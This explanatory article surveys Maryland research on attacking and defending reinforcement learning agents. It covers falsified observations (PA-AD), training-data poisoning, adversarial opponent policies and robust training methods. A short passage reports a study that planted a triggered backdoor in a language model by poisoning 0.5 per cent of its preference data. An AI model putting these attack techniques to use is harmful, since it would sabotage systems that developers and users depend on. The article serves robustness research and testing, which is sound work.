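# University of Maryland research on the adversarial robustness of reinforcement learning agents

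## Reinforcement learning agents, false observations and the Maryland groups

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns to make a series of decisions by trying things out and receiving a numerical reward when they go well. Programs that learn this way play video games, control simulated robots and have driven vehicles. They depend on data from cameras and other sensors, and small deliberate errors in that data can make a capable program fail. Since 2020, two groups at the University of Maryland, led by the computer scientists Furong Huang and Soheil Feizi, have studied how much damage such errors can do, how to train programs that withstand them and how to prove limits on the damage.

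### How an agent learns to play Pong

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other side misses. The agent is the program that plays. Its environment consists of the ball, the opponent and the scoring rules, and the environment's state is where the ball and paddles are and how fast they are moving. The agent receives an observation of that state, here a picture of the screen, and responds with an action, such as moving its paddle up or down. The environment then changes to a new state and gives the agent a reward, +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. An episode is one complete game to 21 points, so the total reward lies between −21 and +21.

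The agent's policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. It is written π(a|s), the probability of choosing action a on receiving observation s, and is usually a neural network. The papers mostly use s for both the state and the observation, since the two are the same when there is no attacker. In the standard Atari set-up, the network receives the last four screens, in greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, because a single screen does not show which way a ball is moving.

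A good move in Pong often pays off only much later, when the ball finally gets past the opponent. The agent therefore needs a measure that looks ahead. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, with distant rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the average over chance events, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point earned 100 steps from now counts as much as about 0.37 of a point earned now. Training searches for the policy with the highest value.

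The Maryland experiments repeatedly use two learning algorithms, DQN and PPO. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced DQN, which trains a network to estimate the future reward of each available action and then takes the action with the highest estimate. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, alternating between collecting new experience and using it to improve the policy.

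PPO is used mainly for the second family of test environments, walking robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. These agents receive a list of measurements, such as joint angles and speeds, rather than a picture as in Pong, and their actions are continuous. The largest robot, Ant, has four legs and eight motorised joints. In the current version, documented in the Farama Foundation's *Ant*, the agent receives a reward of 1 at each step for keeping the torso at a healthy height, plus an amount proportional to forward speed, minus penalties for violent movements and hard contacts. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends early if the robot falls. A negative total usually means the robot travelled backwards.

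The table gives the size of each robot's observation and its natural reward, the total it earns when nobody attacks. The rewards are averages for ordinary PPO agents, taken from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), the Maryland paper on finding the most damaging attack.

| Robot | Body | Numbers in each observation | Natural reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One leg | 11 | 3,167 |
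| Walker | Two legs | 17 | 4,472 |
| HalfCheetah | Flat, two-dimensional runner | 17 | 7,117 |
| Ant | Four legs | 111 | 5,687 |

### What an observation attack changes

In an observation attack, the attacker replaces the true observation s with a false one, s′, within a distance ε of it. The agent then chooses its action from π(a|s′), while the environment continues from the true state s. Most papers measure distance by the largest change to any single value, so in Pong no pixel may get lighter or darker by more than ε.

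Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, illustrate the danger with a car that plans its route from a GPS reading. If the reading is slightly off, a route that would be safe from the reported position takes the car into a wall. The error affects only the reported position, not where the car actually is. Similarly, a falsified camera image misleads a Pong-playing agent without changing the ball's course. Knocking the ball aside or parking a truck across the road changes the environment itself, which is a different kind of attack with its own literature.

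Sensor noise can also give an agent false observations, without any human attacker. An agent's worst-case reward, the reward it earns under the most damaging change of size ε to its observations, is a lower bound on the reward it can expect under any ordinary sensor error of that size.

Researchers classify attacks by when they happen, what the attacker knows and how much the attacker may change. Evasion attacks target a trained agent, while poisoning attacks corrupt the data an agent learns from. Most of the Maryland work concerns evasion, though Yanchao Sun, a member of Huang's lab, also included a chapter on poisoning in a doctoral dissertation, *Towards Robust and Adaptable Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

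Sun and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, which, unlike a black-box attacker, knows the victim's policy network. Their attacker can also observe states, actions and rewards, but it does not know the rules of the environment and cannot interfere with it directly. This is a lot of access to assume for an outsider, but a developer testing an agent before release has it.

The attack budget can apply to each step or to the episode as a whole. With a budget per step, the attacker may change every observation by up to ε and cannot save anything for later. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead fix a total B for the whole episode. If δ₁, δ₂, … are the changes at successive steps, the attacker must keep

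√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B

where ‖δ‖ is the ordinary straight-line length of a change. Spread evenly over 1,000 steps, this allows about B/32 per step. The attacker may also spend all of B on a single frame, and in Pong that can be the better plan, because what the agent does while the ball approaches its paddle matters far more than what it does while the ball is flying away.

### Why a sequence of decisions is a different problem

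Research on fooling neural networks began with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Mislabeling one photograph does not affect how a classifier labels the next. An agent's mistakes can have lasting effects because each action affects which state comes next. A Pong paddle that moves the wrong way for a few frames may not get back in time, even if every later observation is accurate. An Ant that trips loses the reward it would have earned by continuing to walk.

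Many wrong actions do no harm because the agent has time to correct them, so the number of actions an attack changes is a poor measure of the harm it does. But an attacker who plans ahead can forgo small immediate gains and lead the agent, step by step, to a state from which it cannot recover. The first attacks on game-playing agents missed such plans because they treated each observation in isolation.

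### The starting point: work outside Maryland

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) reported those first attacks in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. The lead author is Sandy Huang, then at the University of California, Berkeley, not Maryland's Furong Huang. The team trained agents on four Atari games (Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command) with DQN and two other algorithms. They then attacked the agents with the fast gradient sign method, a quick technique from image classification. It treats the agent's preferred action as the correct answer, calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make that action less likely, and changes every pixel by ε in that direction.

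In many cases, a change of 0.001 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the agent's score by half or more. Ordinary digital images store brightness in 256 levels, so this change is about a quarter of one level. No viewer could notice it, and rounding to an ordinary image file would erase it. An attacker making changes this small has to alter the numbers on their way into the network rather than put a doctored picture in front of the camera. When the team let the attacker change a few pixels by a large amount, the best attack in one Pong position added a fake ball below the real one.

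Agents trained with DQN were generally the most vulnerable. The attacks also worked without access to the victim's network. The team computed the changes on a separate agent trained for the same game and applied them to the victim. The attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less about the victim, but in most games scores still fell substantially, even when the two agents were trained with different algorithms.

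This work lacked any account of the worst that an attacker could do. Zhang and colleagues provided one in 2020 by including the attacker in the mathematical description of the task. They proved that one can calculate the value of any fixed policy under the strongest allowed attack. They also found that the best policy without an attacker may not be robust. In an example with three states, that policy earns no reward under attack, while a policy that acts at random still earns some. In some tasks, among policies that use only the current observation, none is best in every state once the attacker responds to it.

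A further theorem bounds the loss of value by a constant times the largest shift that an allowed change can cause in the agent's action probabilities. The bound became the basis of a training penalty on such shifts, but it is numerically weak. With γ = 0.99, the constant is nearly 20,000 times the largest single reward, while the value cannot fall by more than 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only when the probabilities shift by about 1 per cent or less.

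The same line of work showed that finding the best observation attack is itself a reinforcement learning problem. If the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. The attacker sees the true state s and chooses a false observation s′ as its action. The victim acts on s′, the environment moves to its next state, and the attacker receives the negative of the victim's reward. A heavy penalty rules out any s′ beyond the budget. An optimal policy for this new task is the most damaging attack on the victim, and standard theory guarantees that one exists.

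Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, turned the result into a working attack by training a neural network as the attacker. This learned attack requires running the victim, but not access to the inside of its network. On Ant and HalfCheetah, one of the strongest earlier attacks had brought the robots nearly to a standstill, with less than a tenth of their normal reward. The learned attack made them run in the wrong direction, giving a large negative total reward. However, replacing the ideal attacker with a neural network removes the guarantee, because training may not find the worst attack. A victim that survives a learned attack may therefore still be vulnerable to a stronger one.

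The team also used a small grid world to show that neural networks are only part of the problem. The agent chose its moves from an exact table of the best ones instead of using a neural network, but an attacker who could shift the agent's apparent position by one square still repeatedly steered it into a trap.

The learned attack is harder to use when observations are large, because the attacker must choose a value for every number in the observation. Ant has 111 numbers at each step, but a Pong player with four screens of 84 by 84 pixels has 28,224. Sun and colleagues found that, with the training time they allowed, this kind of attack barely lowered the scores of Atari agents. They designed their own method, PA-AD, to overcome this problem.

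### The Maryland groups

Four people wrote that paper, and *UMD Team Wins Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2021 Workshop* (2021), from the university's Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS), gives their positions at the time. Yanchao Sun was Furong Huang's doctoral student, Ruijie Zheng was an undergraduate, and Yongyuan Liang, a student at Sun Yat-sen University in China, had spent the summer as Huang's intern. Xiangyu Liu also researches this subject in Huang's lab. Feizi's group, which included Aounon Kumar and Alexander Levine, took a proof-based approach, and its main contribution is certificates, which are guarantees that hold against every attack within a budget.

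Huang is also affiliated with TRAILS, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, whose *Furong Huang* page lists her expertise as trustworthy machine learning. The 2021 paper received funding from the National Science Foundation, from faculty fellowships paid for by Adobe, Capital One and JP Morgan, and from GARD, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. According to DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and the agency wanted ones that work against broad categories. Maryland's share of the programme was a four-year grant led by the computer scientist Tom Goldstein, with Huang among the partners. The project's goals included mathematical proof that certain attacks cannot succeed, according to UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*.

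Huang's attention has since moved towards physical machines. In a 2026 interview, the University of Maryland's *Furong Huang Builds AI Systems Designed to Act Reliably*, she describes a new laboratory with robot arms, four-legged robots and mobile manipulators. One project there sends a robot into an unmapped building. Much of her current interest is in world models, which she describes as letting an agent anticipate the consequences of its actions. She says reliability also involves anticipation, since people should be able to understand a system and anticipate what it will do, and its designers should prevent misuse as well as accidents.

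## How to find the attack that costs an agent most

An attack that does the most harm at each step can do less harm than another attack over a whole episode. Suppose an agent has three actions. Action A gives a reward of 10 and ends the game. Action B gives 5 and ends it. Action C gives 6 and leads to a second state, where an agent that isn't attacked can expect another 2. But in that state, an attacker can trick the agent into a move that loses it 20.

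Suppose too that the attacker's budget is large enough to force any of the three actions. A short-sighted attacker forces the action that the victim rates lowest. The victim's ratings are 10 for A, 5 for B and 8 for C, so it takes B and gets 5. An attacker who plans ahead forces C and then the losing move, which leaves the victim with 6 − 20 = −14. The short-sighted attacker misses this because the ratings are calculated as if nobody will interfere after the current step.

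Most attacks designed by 2021 followed short-sighted rules. Sun and colleagues sorted the attacks into four types: making the victim's best action less likely, making its worst action more likely, steering it towards low-rated actions, and changing its action probabilities as much as possible. For each type, they built a small task in which following the rule can miss the most damaging attack.

### Attacking the policy instead of the picture

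The learned attack of Zhang and colleagues, which Sun's team calls SA-RL, plans ahead but works poorly on observations as large as Pong's screens. Sun's team reduced the search for an attack to a smaller problem with the same solution.

The environment responds only to the victim's action, so falsifying the picture has the same effect as giving the victim a different policy. If h is the attacker's rule for turning a true observation into a false one, that policy is

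π_h(a|s) = π(a|h(s))

The attacker can therefore search among policies instead of images. Pong has six actions and other Atari games have up to 18, so the victim's response to any screen is a list of at most 18 probabilities. The search is also simpler because the effect of a changed action depends only on the game, whereas the effect of a changed pixel also depends on the victim's network.

The budget still limits the attacker to policies that some allowed change to the picture can produce. Computing that whole set is impractical, but Theorem 4 of the paper shows which part of it to search. Suppose that in one state the victim moves left, stays put or moves right with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. An attacker who favours left over right might shift these to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, then to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. If the policy in all other states stays fixed, the victim's value rises across both shifts,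 falls across both, or stays the same.

Once an attacker has found a harmful direction, pushing as far as the budget allows does not weaken the attack. According to the theorem, at least one of the most damaging policies lies on the outer edge of the available set, where no allowed change to the picture would push the probabilities further in the same direction.

### How PA-AD works

PA-AD, short for Policy Adversarial Actor Director, divides the attack into two jobs. The "director" is a neural network that learns which way to push the victim's choice. The "actor" is a calculation that finds a false observation to produce that push, and it does no learning of its own. One step of an attack on a Pong player that chooses its moves at random from π runs as follows:

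1. The director receives the true screen and picks a direction. This is a list of six numbers, one per action, that add up to zero, since any probability gained by one action must come from the others.
2. The actor uses the victim's network to compute the false screen, within ε of the true one, that moves the victim's probabilities furthest in that direction.
3. The victim receives the false screen and acts on it.
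4. The game continues from its true state, and the director receives the negative of the victim's reward.
5. The director updates its own policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

Because the director learns from rewards over the whole episode, it can discover plans like the one that forces action C.

Once trained, many agents always take the action they rate highest. To attack one, the director picks a target action, and the actor searches for the image that makes the victim rate that action as far above the others as possible. For robots, the director picks a set of motor commands, and the actor brings the victim's commands as close to them as it can. On Ant, the director chooses eight numbers at each step, while SA-RL chooses 111.

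Theorem 7 states that for any task, fixed victim and budget, a director that solves its problem perfectly, together with the actor, produces the most damaging attack the budget allows.

### Results on undefended agents

Sun and colleagues attacked DQN agents on seven Atari games and A2C agents on six. A2C, like PPO, adjusts the policy directly. The researchers trained both SA-RL and PA-AD for 5 million frames against DQN and 10 million against A2C, and averaged the scores over 1,000 episodes. They also attacked PPO agents on four MuJoCo robots, averaging over 50 episodes. The table shows some of the average scores. The budget ε applies to pixels scaled from 0 to 1 in Atari and to sensor readings on the robots, so Atari and robot budgets are not comparable.

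| Victim and task | ε | No attack | Best short-sighted attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| PPO, Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| PPO, Walker | 0.05 | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| PPO, HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
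| PPO, Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

PA-AD made a Pong agent that had won every point lose every point. It changed each pixel by 0.0002, whereas the first attacks on Atari agents had often halved scores with changes of 0.001. Random noise of the same size as PA-AD's changes didn't affect the Pong score and lowered the Ant agent's score only to 5,261.

PA-AD left agents with the lowest average reward in all 13 Atari tests, but not always by much. On Seaquest with DQN and Pong with A2C, its lead over the best short-sighted attack was far smaller than the ordinary variation between episodes, so planning ahead evidently matters more in some games than in others.

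The team also investigated why such tiny changes work. They compared a Pong-playing DQN agent with an image classifier of similar design, trying to force a randomly chosen wrong answer from each with changes of up to 0.005 per pixel. They succeeded 15 per cent of the time with the classifier and every time with the agent. They attribute this to a difference in training: a classifier is trained to score the right label well above the others, while DQN is trained only to estimate future reward accurately. Two actions in Pong often have nearly the same future reward, so a small change to the image can reverse their order.

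### What "optimal" means here

Theorem 7 describes the problem that PA-AD is designed to solve and assumes that the director and actor both solve their parts exactly, which neither does in practice. In these tests, the actor took a single step of the fast gradient sign method, the quick technique from the first attacks on Atari agents. For victims that choose actions at random, it also used a looser objective, the sum of the push's size and its closeness to the director's chosen direction. The director, like SA-RL's attacker, is a neural network whose training may not find the best plan.

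PA-AD did not find the most damaging attack on HalfCheetah, which shows a gap between theorem and practice. It lowered the robot's reward to only −356, while SA-RL lowered it to −660.

The approximation came close to the worst possible outcome in MountainCar, a small task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The lowest possible score is −200. PA-AD reduced a DQN agent's score to −199.45, while SA-RL reduced it to −128 in the same number of training steps.

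In larger tasks, the strength of an attack depends heavily on tuning. On Walker, the team tried 216 combinations of training settings for each method. About a fifth of the PA-AD attackers brought the robot's reward below 2,000, compared with only one SA-RL attacker. Most SA-RL attackers left it above 4,000, close to its reward without an attack. Even with PA-AD, most attackers were much weaker than the best one. The robot scores in the table come from the strongest of 50 trained PA-AD attackers. A developer who trained only one attacker could easily conclude that a fragile agent was safe.

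The score under PA-AD is thus only an upper limit on the victim's worst-case reward, except in Pong and RoadRunner, where the attack brought the victim down to the lowest possible scores, −21 and 0.

PA-AD also needs white-box access, because the actor computes its changes from the victim's network. Sun and colleagues argue that the method is therefore more useful to developers testing their own agents than to attackers. They used it to break agents that earlier methods had hardened, and built a training method called PA-ATLA around it. An attacker without this access could compute the false observations on a stand-in agent, as Sandy Huang's team did, but the optimality guarantee would no longer apply. Sun's team did not test how well this works.

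### Poisoning an agent while it learns

PA-AD does not change the victim's policy, so the agent recovers once the false observations stop. An attacker who corrupts the training data can damage the policy permanently. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) presents such an attack, VA2C-P, for algorithms such as PPO and A2C.

The attacker intercepts each batch of experience that the agent collects and may alter the recorded states, actions or rewards before the agent uses them to update its policy. It may alter at most C of the K batches in the training run, and the total change to any one batch may not exceed ε.

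The attacker does not know the rules of the environment and cannot experiment in it. It also cannot see future batches, because the agent has not collected them yet and their contents will depend on what the agent learns now. Poisoning can even backfire, because a false reward that steers the agent away from the best immediate reward may lead it to a part of the environment where it finds something better.

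VA2C-P simulates each update before deciding whether to attack. The attacker knows which learning algorithm the agent uses, so it can run the update itself, once on the true batch and once on a poisoned version, and measure how much the resulting policies differ. A large difference means that the agent is easy to mislead then. The attacker ranks this difference among all those measured so far. For example, if it has 20 attacks left and 100 batches to go, it attacks when the current difference is in the top fifth. The attacker needs no knowledge of the environment beyond the agent's own experience.

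To design the poison, the attacker trains a "critic", a network that estimates the value of the agent's current policy. The agent's own estimates become unreliable once its data are false, but the attacker sees the true batches. The attacker uses the critic to find the allowed change that makes the next update lower the agent's expected reward the most. VA2C-P optimizes only the next update, so unlike PA-AD, it does not aim for the most damaging attack over the whole run.

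Sun, Huo and Huang tested the method with four learning algorithms on five tasks, including Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, with ten runs of each. VA2C-P lowered the agents' rewards much more than random poisoning did, and in almost every case more than the same poison applied at random moments, so the timing rule also helps. Random poisoning sometimes improved the agent. A black-box version, which trains an imitation of the agent on the same data, was weaker but still effective. In two simple tasks, the attacker could also make the agent learn a chosen policy of always moving right. The reward-lowering tests compared VA2C-P only with random poisoning and a simplified VA2C-P, because no earlier poisoning method existed for these algorithms.

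Huang's lab later applied poisoning to language models, which developers often tune on pairs of answers that people have ranked. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) reversed the rankings of selected pairs and added a trigger to their prompts. They found that corrupting 0.5 per cent of the data this way was enough to make a model give harmful answers whenever the trigger appeared. Pairs picked at random had to make up 4 to 5 per cent of the data for a similar effect, and without a trigger even well-chosen pairs had to make up about 25 per cent.

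### Attacking through another agent

Even if an agent's sensors and training data are well protected, an attacker who controls another agent in the same environment can behave in ways that confuse it, while its observations remain accurate. Researchers call such behaviour an adversarial policy. Earlier adversarial policies had beaten some of the best game-playing agents after training for less than 3 per cent as long as their victims, but their behaviour was often so odd that a single still image was enough to reveal the attack.

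*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker with only partial control of the other agent, as in a hijacking that meets resistance. At each step, the attacker chooses that agent's action with probability p, and otherwise the agent follows its normal policy. Setting p to 1 gives the attacker full control, as in the earlier work.

The team proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attack can change the victim's value by at most

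2p / (1 − γ)²

Like Zhang and colleagues' bound for observation attacks, this limit is loose for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, it is informative only when p is below 0.005. Still, it shows that an attacker with very little control can do only limited harm, whatever policy it uses.

A smaller p also makes the attack harder to notice. In RoboSumo, where simulated robots try to push each other out of a ring, an attacker with p = 0.2 won as often as one with full control, but the victim's observations stayed much closer to those of a normal match.

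Retraining the victim to defend against the attacker that beat it may make it weaker against others. Training both sides together can also fail. In rock-paper-scissors, if the attacker favours rock, the victim learns to play paper, the attacker switches to scissors, and the two can keep cycling without ever learning the safe policy of playing all three equally often.

Liu and colleagues avoid this by making the attacker learn much faster than the victim. In one version, the attacker finds its best response to the victim's current policy before the victim takes each small learning step. In another, which needs less computation, both learn continuously but the attacker takes far larger steps. Either way, the victim trains against something close to the most damaging attacker for its current policy, so each step improves its worst-case performance rather than its performance against one specific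 attacker.

They proved that, averaged over training, the victim's worst-case reward comes as close as desired to the best that any policy could achieve, in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the task. The proof covers policies stored as a table, with a separate probability for every action in every state, but not neural networks. It also requires that the task not be too hard to explore, and it bounds the gap between the victim and the most robust policy, not how well that policy performs.

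The experiments suggest that the idea also works for neural networks. In Kuhn poker, a version of the game small enough for a computer to calculate the best response exactly, victims that trained against this best response became the hardest to exploit. The two-speed method, which needs less computation, came close when the attacker learned sufficiently faster than the victim. In RoboSumo no exact calculation is possible, so the team trained new attackers against the finished victims, with p set to 0.3, 0.7 and 1. These attackers did worse against victims from the two-speed method than against victims that had trained with an attacker learning at the same speed, with copies of themselves, or with a mixture of past opponents.

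## Training agents to keep working under attack

An ordinary Ant agent earns a reward of 5,687 when nobody attacks it and −2,580 under the PA-AD attack with a budget of ε = 0.15. Researchers have since developed several ways to train agents that withstand such attacks. The table compares them on this test.

| Training method | What it prepares the agent for | No attack | Under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
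| Ordinary PPO | Accurate observations | 5,687 | −2,580 |
| SA-PPO | Small changes to any observation | 4,292 | −1,296 |
| ATLA-PPO | A learned attacker (SA-RL) | 5,359 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | A stronger learned attacker (PA-AD) | 5,469 | 2,986 |
| WocaR-PPO | The worst action an attacker could cause | 5,596 | 3,164 |
| PROTECTED | Attacks of unknown strength | 5,769 | 4,312 |

All these figures come from Furong Huang's lab. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first five rows, and *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) added the last. The lab also designed PA-AD and the last three training methods, so it was testing its own defences with its own attack.

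Liang and colleagues trained 100 attackers of each learned type and reported the lowest reward, but these scores are still upper limits on worst-case reward. Small gaps in the table also mean little. For example, the gap of 178 between PA-ATLA-PPO and WocaR-PPO is about half of PA-ATLA-PPO's standard deviation across episodes.

### Small changes to any observation

SA-PPO is ordinary PPO training with an added penalty, proposed by Zhang and colleagues in 2020, on shifts in the agent's action probabilities. For each observation, the method estimates how far a change of up to ε could move the agent's action, and training reduces that distance. This makes the network smoother, meaning that it responds similarly to similar observations.

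Smoothing works well against attacks that treat each step separately. When an attacker pushed Ant's action as far as possible at every step, SA-PPO kept the reward at 4,662, compared with 1,759 for ordinary PPO. But SA-PPO failed against PA-AD, which plans ahead.

Liang and colleagues explain the failure with the example of an agent that can walk home by two routes, one of which passes a bomb. Both routes are equally good if nobody attacks, but near the bomb a tiny deviation is fatal. Smoothing makes deviations smaller on both routes but gives the agent no reason to prefer the safer one.

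Smoothing can also lower an agent's natural reward, which is its reward when it isn't under attack. On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO's natural reward was 3,632, about half of ordinary PPO's 7,117. A likely reason is that a network that reacts less to false differences between observations also reacts less to real ones.

### An attacker that learns alongside the agent

An agent that trains under attack can learn to avoid harmful mistakes because it experiences their consequences. ATLA, introduced in a 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, alternates between training the agent against a fixed attacker and training the attacker against a fixed agent. The Maryland version, PA-ATLA, replaces ATLA's SA-RL attacker with PA-AD.

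Agents trained this way can resist the kind of attacker they trained with but do worse against others. ATLA's Ant agent earned a reward of 3,765 against SA-RL, the kind of attacker it had trained with, but only 220 against PA-AD. On Hopper, PA-ATLA earned 2,521 against PA-AD but 1,529 against SA-RL, slightly less than ATLA did. PA-ATLA's Walker learned to hop on one leg, which Liang and colleagues suspect suits one particular attacker.

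The attacker also needs its own training steps. On Hopper, both methods used 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for SA-PPO. The attacker's task can be harder to learn than the agent's.

### The worst action an attacker could cause

WocaR-RL (Worst-case-aware Robust RL) trains an agent without using an attacker. It estimates how much harm the best possible attacker could do, using only the experience the agent already collects. A false observation does harm only through the action it causes, so the method works out which actions an attacker could induce in each state and assumes the agent will take the worst one.

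Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and the strongest allowed attack follows. Let A(s′) be the set of actions that some false observation within ε of the next state s′ would make the agent take. WocaR-RL repeatedly updates its estimate of Q towards

R(s, a) + γ × (the lowest Q(s′, a′) for any a′ in A(s′))

averaged over the possible next states. Liang and colleagues call this rule the worst-attack Bellman operator. They proved that applying it repeatedly leads to the exact value of the policy under the strongest attack.

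Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. In the next state, the attacker can make the agent choose either of two actions, worth 10 and 2. A third action is worth −50, but no allowed change to the observation would make the agent choose it. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Assuming the agent would freely choose the best action would give 10, and ignoring the limit on the attacker's changes would give −44.

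Finding the exact set A(s′) is impractical for a neural network, so WocaR-RL bounds the network's outputs instead. It starts with the range of values each input could take under attack and calculates, layer by layer, the highest and lowest values the network could output. In an Atari game, an action counts as inducible if its highest possible rating exceeds the lowest possible rating of every other action. For a robot, the set contains all motor commands between the calculated limits, and the method searches it for the most harmful one.

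These bounds include every action that an attacker could induce, but they may also include some that no attacker could, so the method is cautious. If the bounds wrongly included the third action in the example, the target would drop to −44. The method's estimate still isn't a certificate (a proved guarantee), because a second neural network has to learn it from limited data. In tests, the estimate rose and fell with the reward under PA-AD but was on a different scale.

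Training then favours actions with both a high ordinary value and a high worst-case value. It also includes SA-PPO's smoothing penalty, with extra weight on critical states. The weight of a state is the difference in value between its best and worst actions. In Pong, this difference is large when the ball is close to the agent's paddle.

Liang and colleagues tested the DQN version on four Atari games with ε = 3/255, nearly 60 times the change that had made an undefended Pong agent lose every point. In BankHeist, it scored 754 under PA-AD. Two earlier defences, SA-DQN (the DQN version of SA-PPO) and RADIAL-DQN, scored 489 and 508. In Pong, it still won almost every point. In RoadRunner, however, its score fell by over 80 per cent, from 44,156 to 8,239, though it was still the best of the four agents.

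WocaR-RL also needed less training than PA-ATLA. On Walker, it used 2 million steps, compared with PA-ATLA's 5 million, and earned about 20 per cent more reward under the strongest attack. On Ant, it used 7.5 million steps, while PA-ATLA used 10 million. When the team stopped PA-ATLA at 7.5 million steps, its reward under PA-AD was 1,765, down from 2,986 after the full 10 million.

An outside study, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), shows how much WocaR-RL depends on its smoothing penalty. The researchers trained agents with WocaR-RL's worst-case objective alone, with SA-PPO's smoothing alone and with both. They then tested each agent against 2,328 attackers, including 1,296 PA-AD attackers with different settings. The table gives each agent's lowest average reward under the three types of attack.

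| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing only | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| Worst-case objective only | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| Both | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |

On Walker, neither WocaR-RL's worst-case objective nor the smoothing penalty works alone, but together they preserve most of the agent's reward. Andam and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, proving that an attack can reduce an agent's reward by no more than the sum of two terms, one matching the objective and the other the penalty. Training that reduces only one term doesn't stop the other from growing.

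The published WocaR-RL already combines the two, so these results support its design, but they don't confirm all its scores. On Hopper, the combination earned less than half of 2,390, the lowest reward Liang and colleagues had reported for their agent. The two tests aren't directly comparable because the teams used different networks and the outside team put no extra weight on critical states.

### Errors that persist from one step to the next

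The attacks described so far can push a sensor reading up at one step and down at the next, but real disturbances usually change more slowly. Wind that is blowing a robot to the left will probably still be blowing left a moment later.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, studied attacks with this property. The usual budget still limits each change to ε, but a second limit, ε̄, applies to the difference between successive changes:

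‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

In most of their tests, ε̄ was one fifth of ε, so an attacker needed at least ten steps to move a reading from one extreme to the other. If ε̄ is 2ε or more, the second limit has no effect.

An extra limit on an attacker can make strong attacks easier to find, though it can't make the best possible attack stronger. A steady push in one direction can also be harder for a robot to withstand than alternating pushes. When the team loosened the second limit, their trained attackers did less harm to a WocaR-RL agent, although every earlier attack was still allowed. The less restricted attackers had evidently missed some of the most damaging attacks, which is another reason to treat an agent's scores under learned attacks as upper bounds on its worst-case performance.

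The team's defence, GRAD, treats training as a game between two growing sets of policies, one for the agent and one for the attacker. Each round works as follows:

1. GRAD records how much reward each agent policy earns against each attacker.
2. From these results, it calculates a mixture of policies for each side, such that neither side could do better by switching to another policy in its set.
3. It trains a new agent policy against attackers drawn from the attackers' mixture and adds it to the agent's set.
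4. It trains a new attacker in the same way and adds it to the attackers' set.

ATLA trains the agent only against the latest attacker, so the agent may forget how to handle earlier ones. GRAD keeps old attackers in the set and continues to train the agent against them as long as they remain useful to the attacking side.

Liang and colleagues tested GRAD on Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah, Ant and a more complex simulated robot called Humanoid, training new attackers against each finished agent. Under slowly changing observation attacks, GRAD's average reward was 45 per cent higher than the strongest competing method's. One competitor, a version of PA-ATLA, had trained against the same kind of attack, so such training alone doesn't explain the difference. GRAD also did better when attackers altered the robots' actions instead of their observations.

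The team proved that GRAD approaches an equilibrium, a pair of mixtures that neither side can improve on by changing its own, but only for tasks with a finite number of steps and a fixed number of discrete actions. The robots choose from a continuous range of motor commands, so the proof doesn't cover these experiments. GRAD also takes a lot of computation because each round trains new policies for both sides, and in some games methods of this type can need exponentially many rounds.

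### Attacks of unknown strength

An agent that always prepares for the worst may perform less well than it could when it isn't under attack. A robot that crouches to withstand a shove, for example, may run more slowly even when nobody shoves it. On HalfCheetah, WocaR-PPO earned a reward of 6,032 without an attack, compared with 7,117 for ordinary PPO. Real attackers may also be weak or only occasionally active, since they first have to get past whatever protects the sensors.

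PROTECTED, Liu and colleagues' method, keeps several policies and, after deployment, learns which to use. During training, it adds policies one at a time. Each new policy must do better than all the existing ones against at least one attacker, which keeps out policies that are never the best choice.

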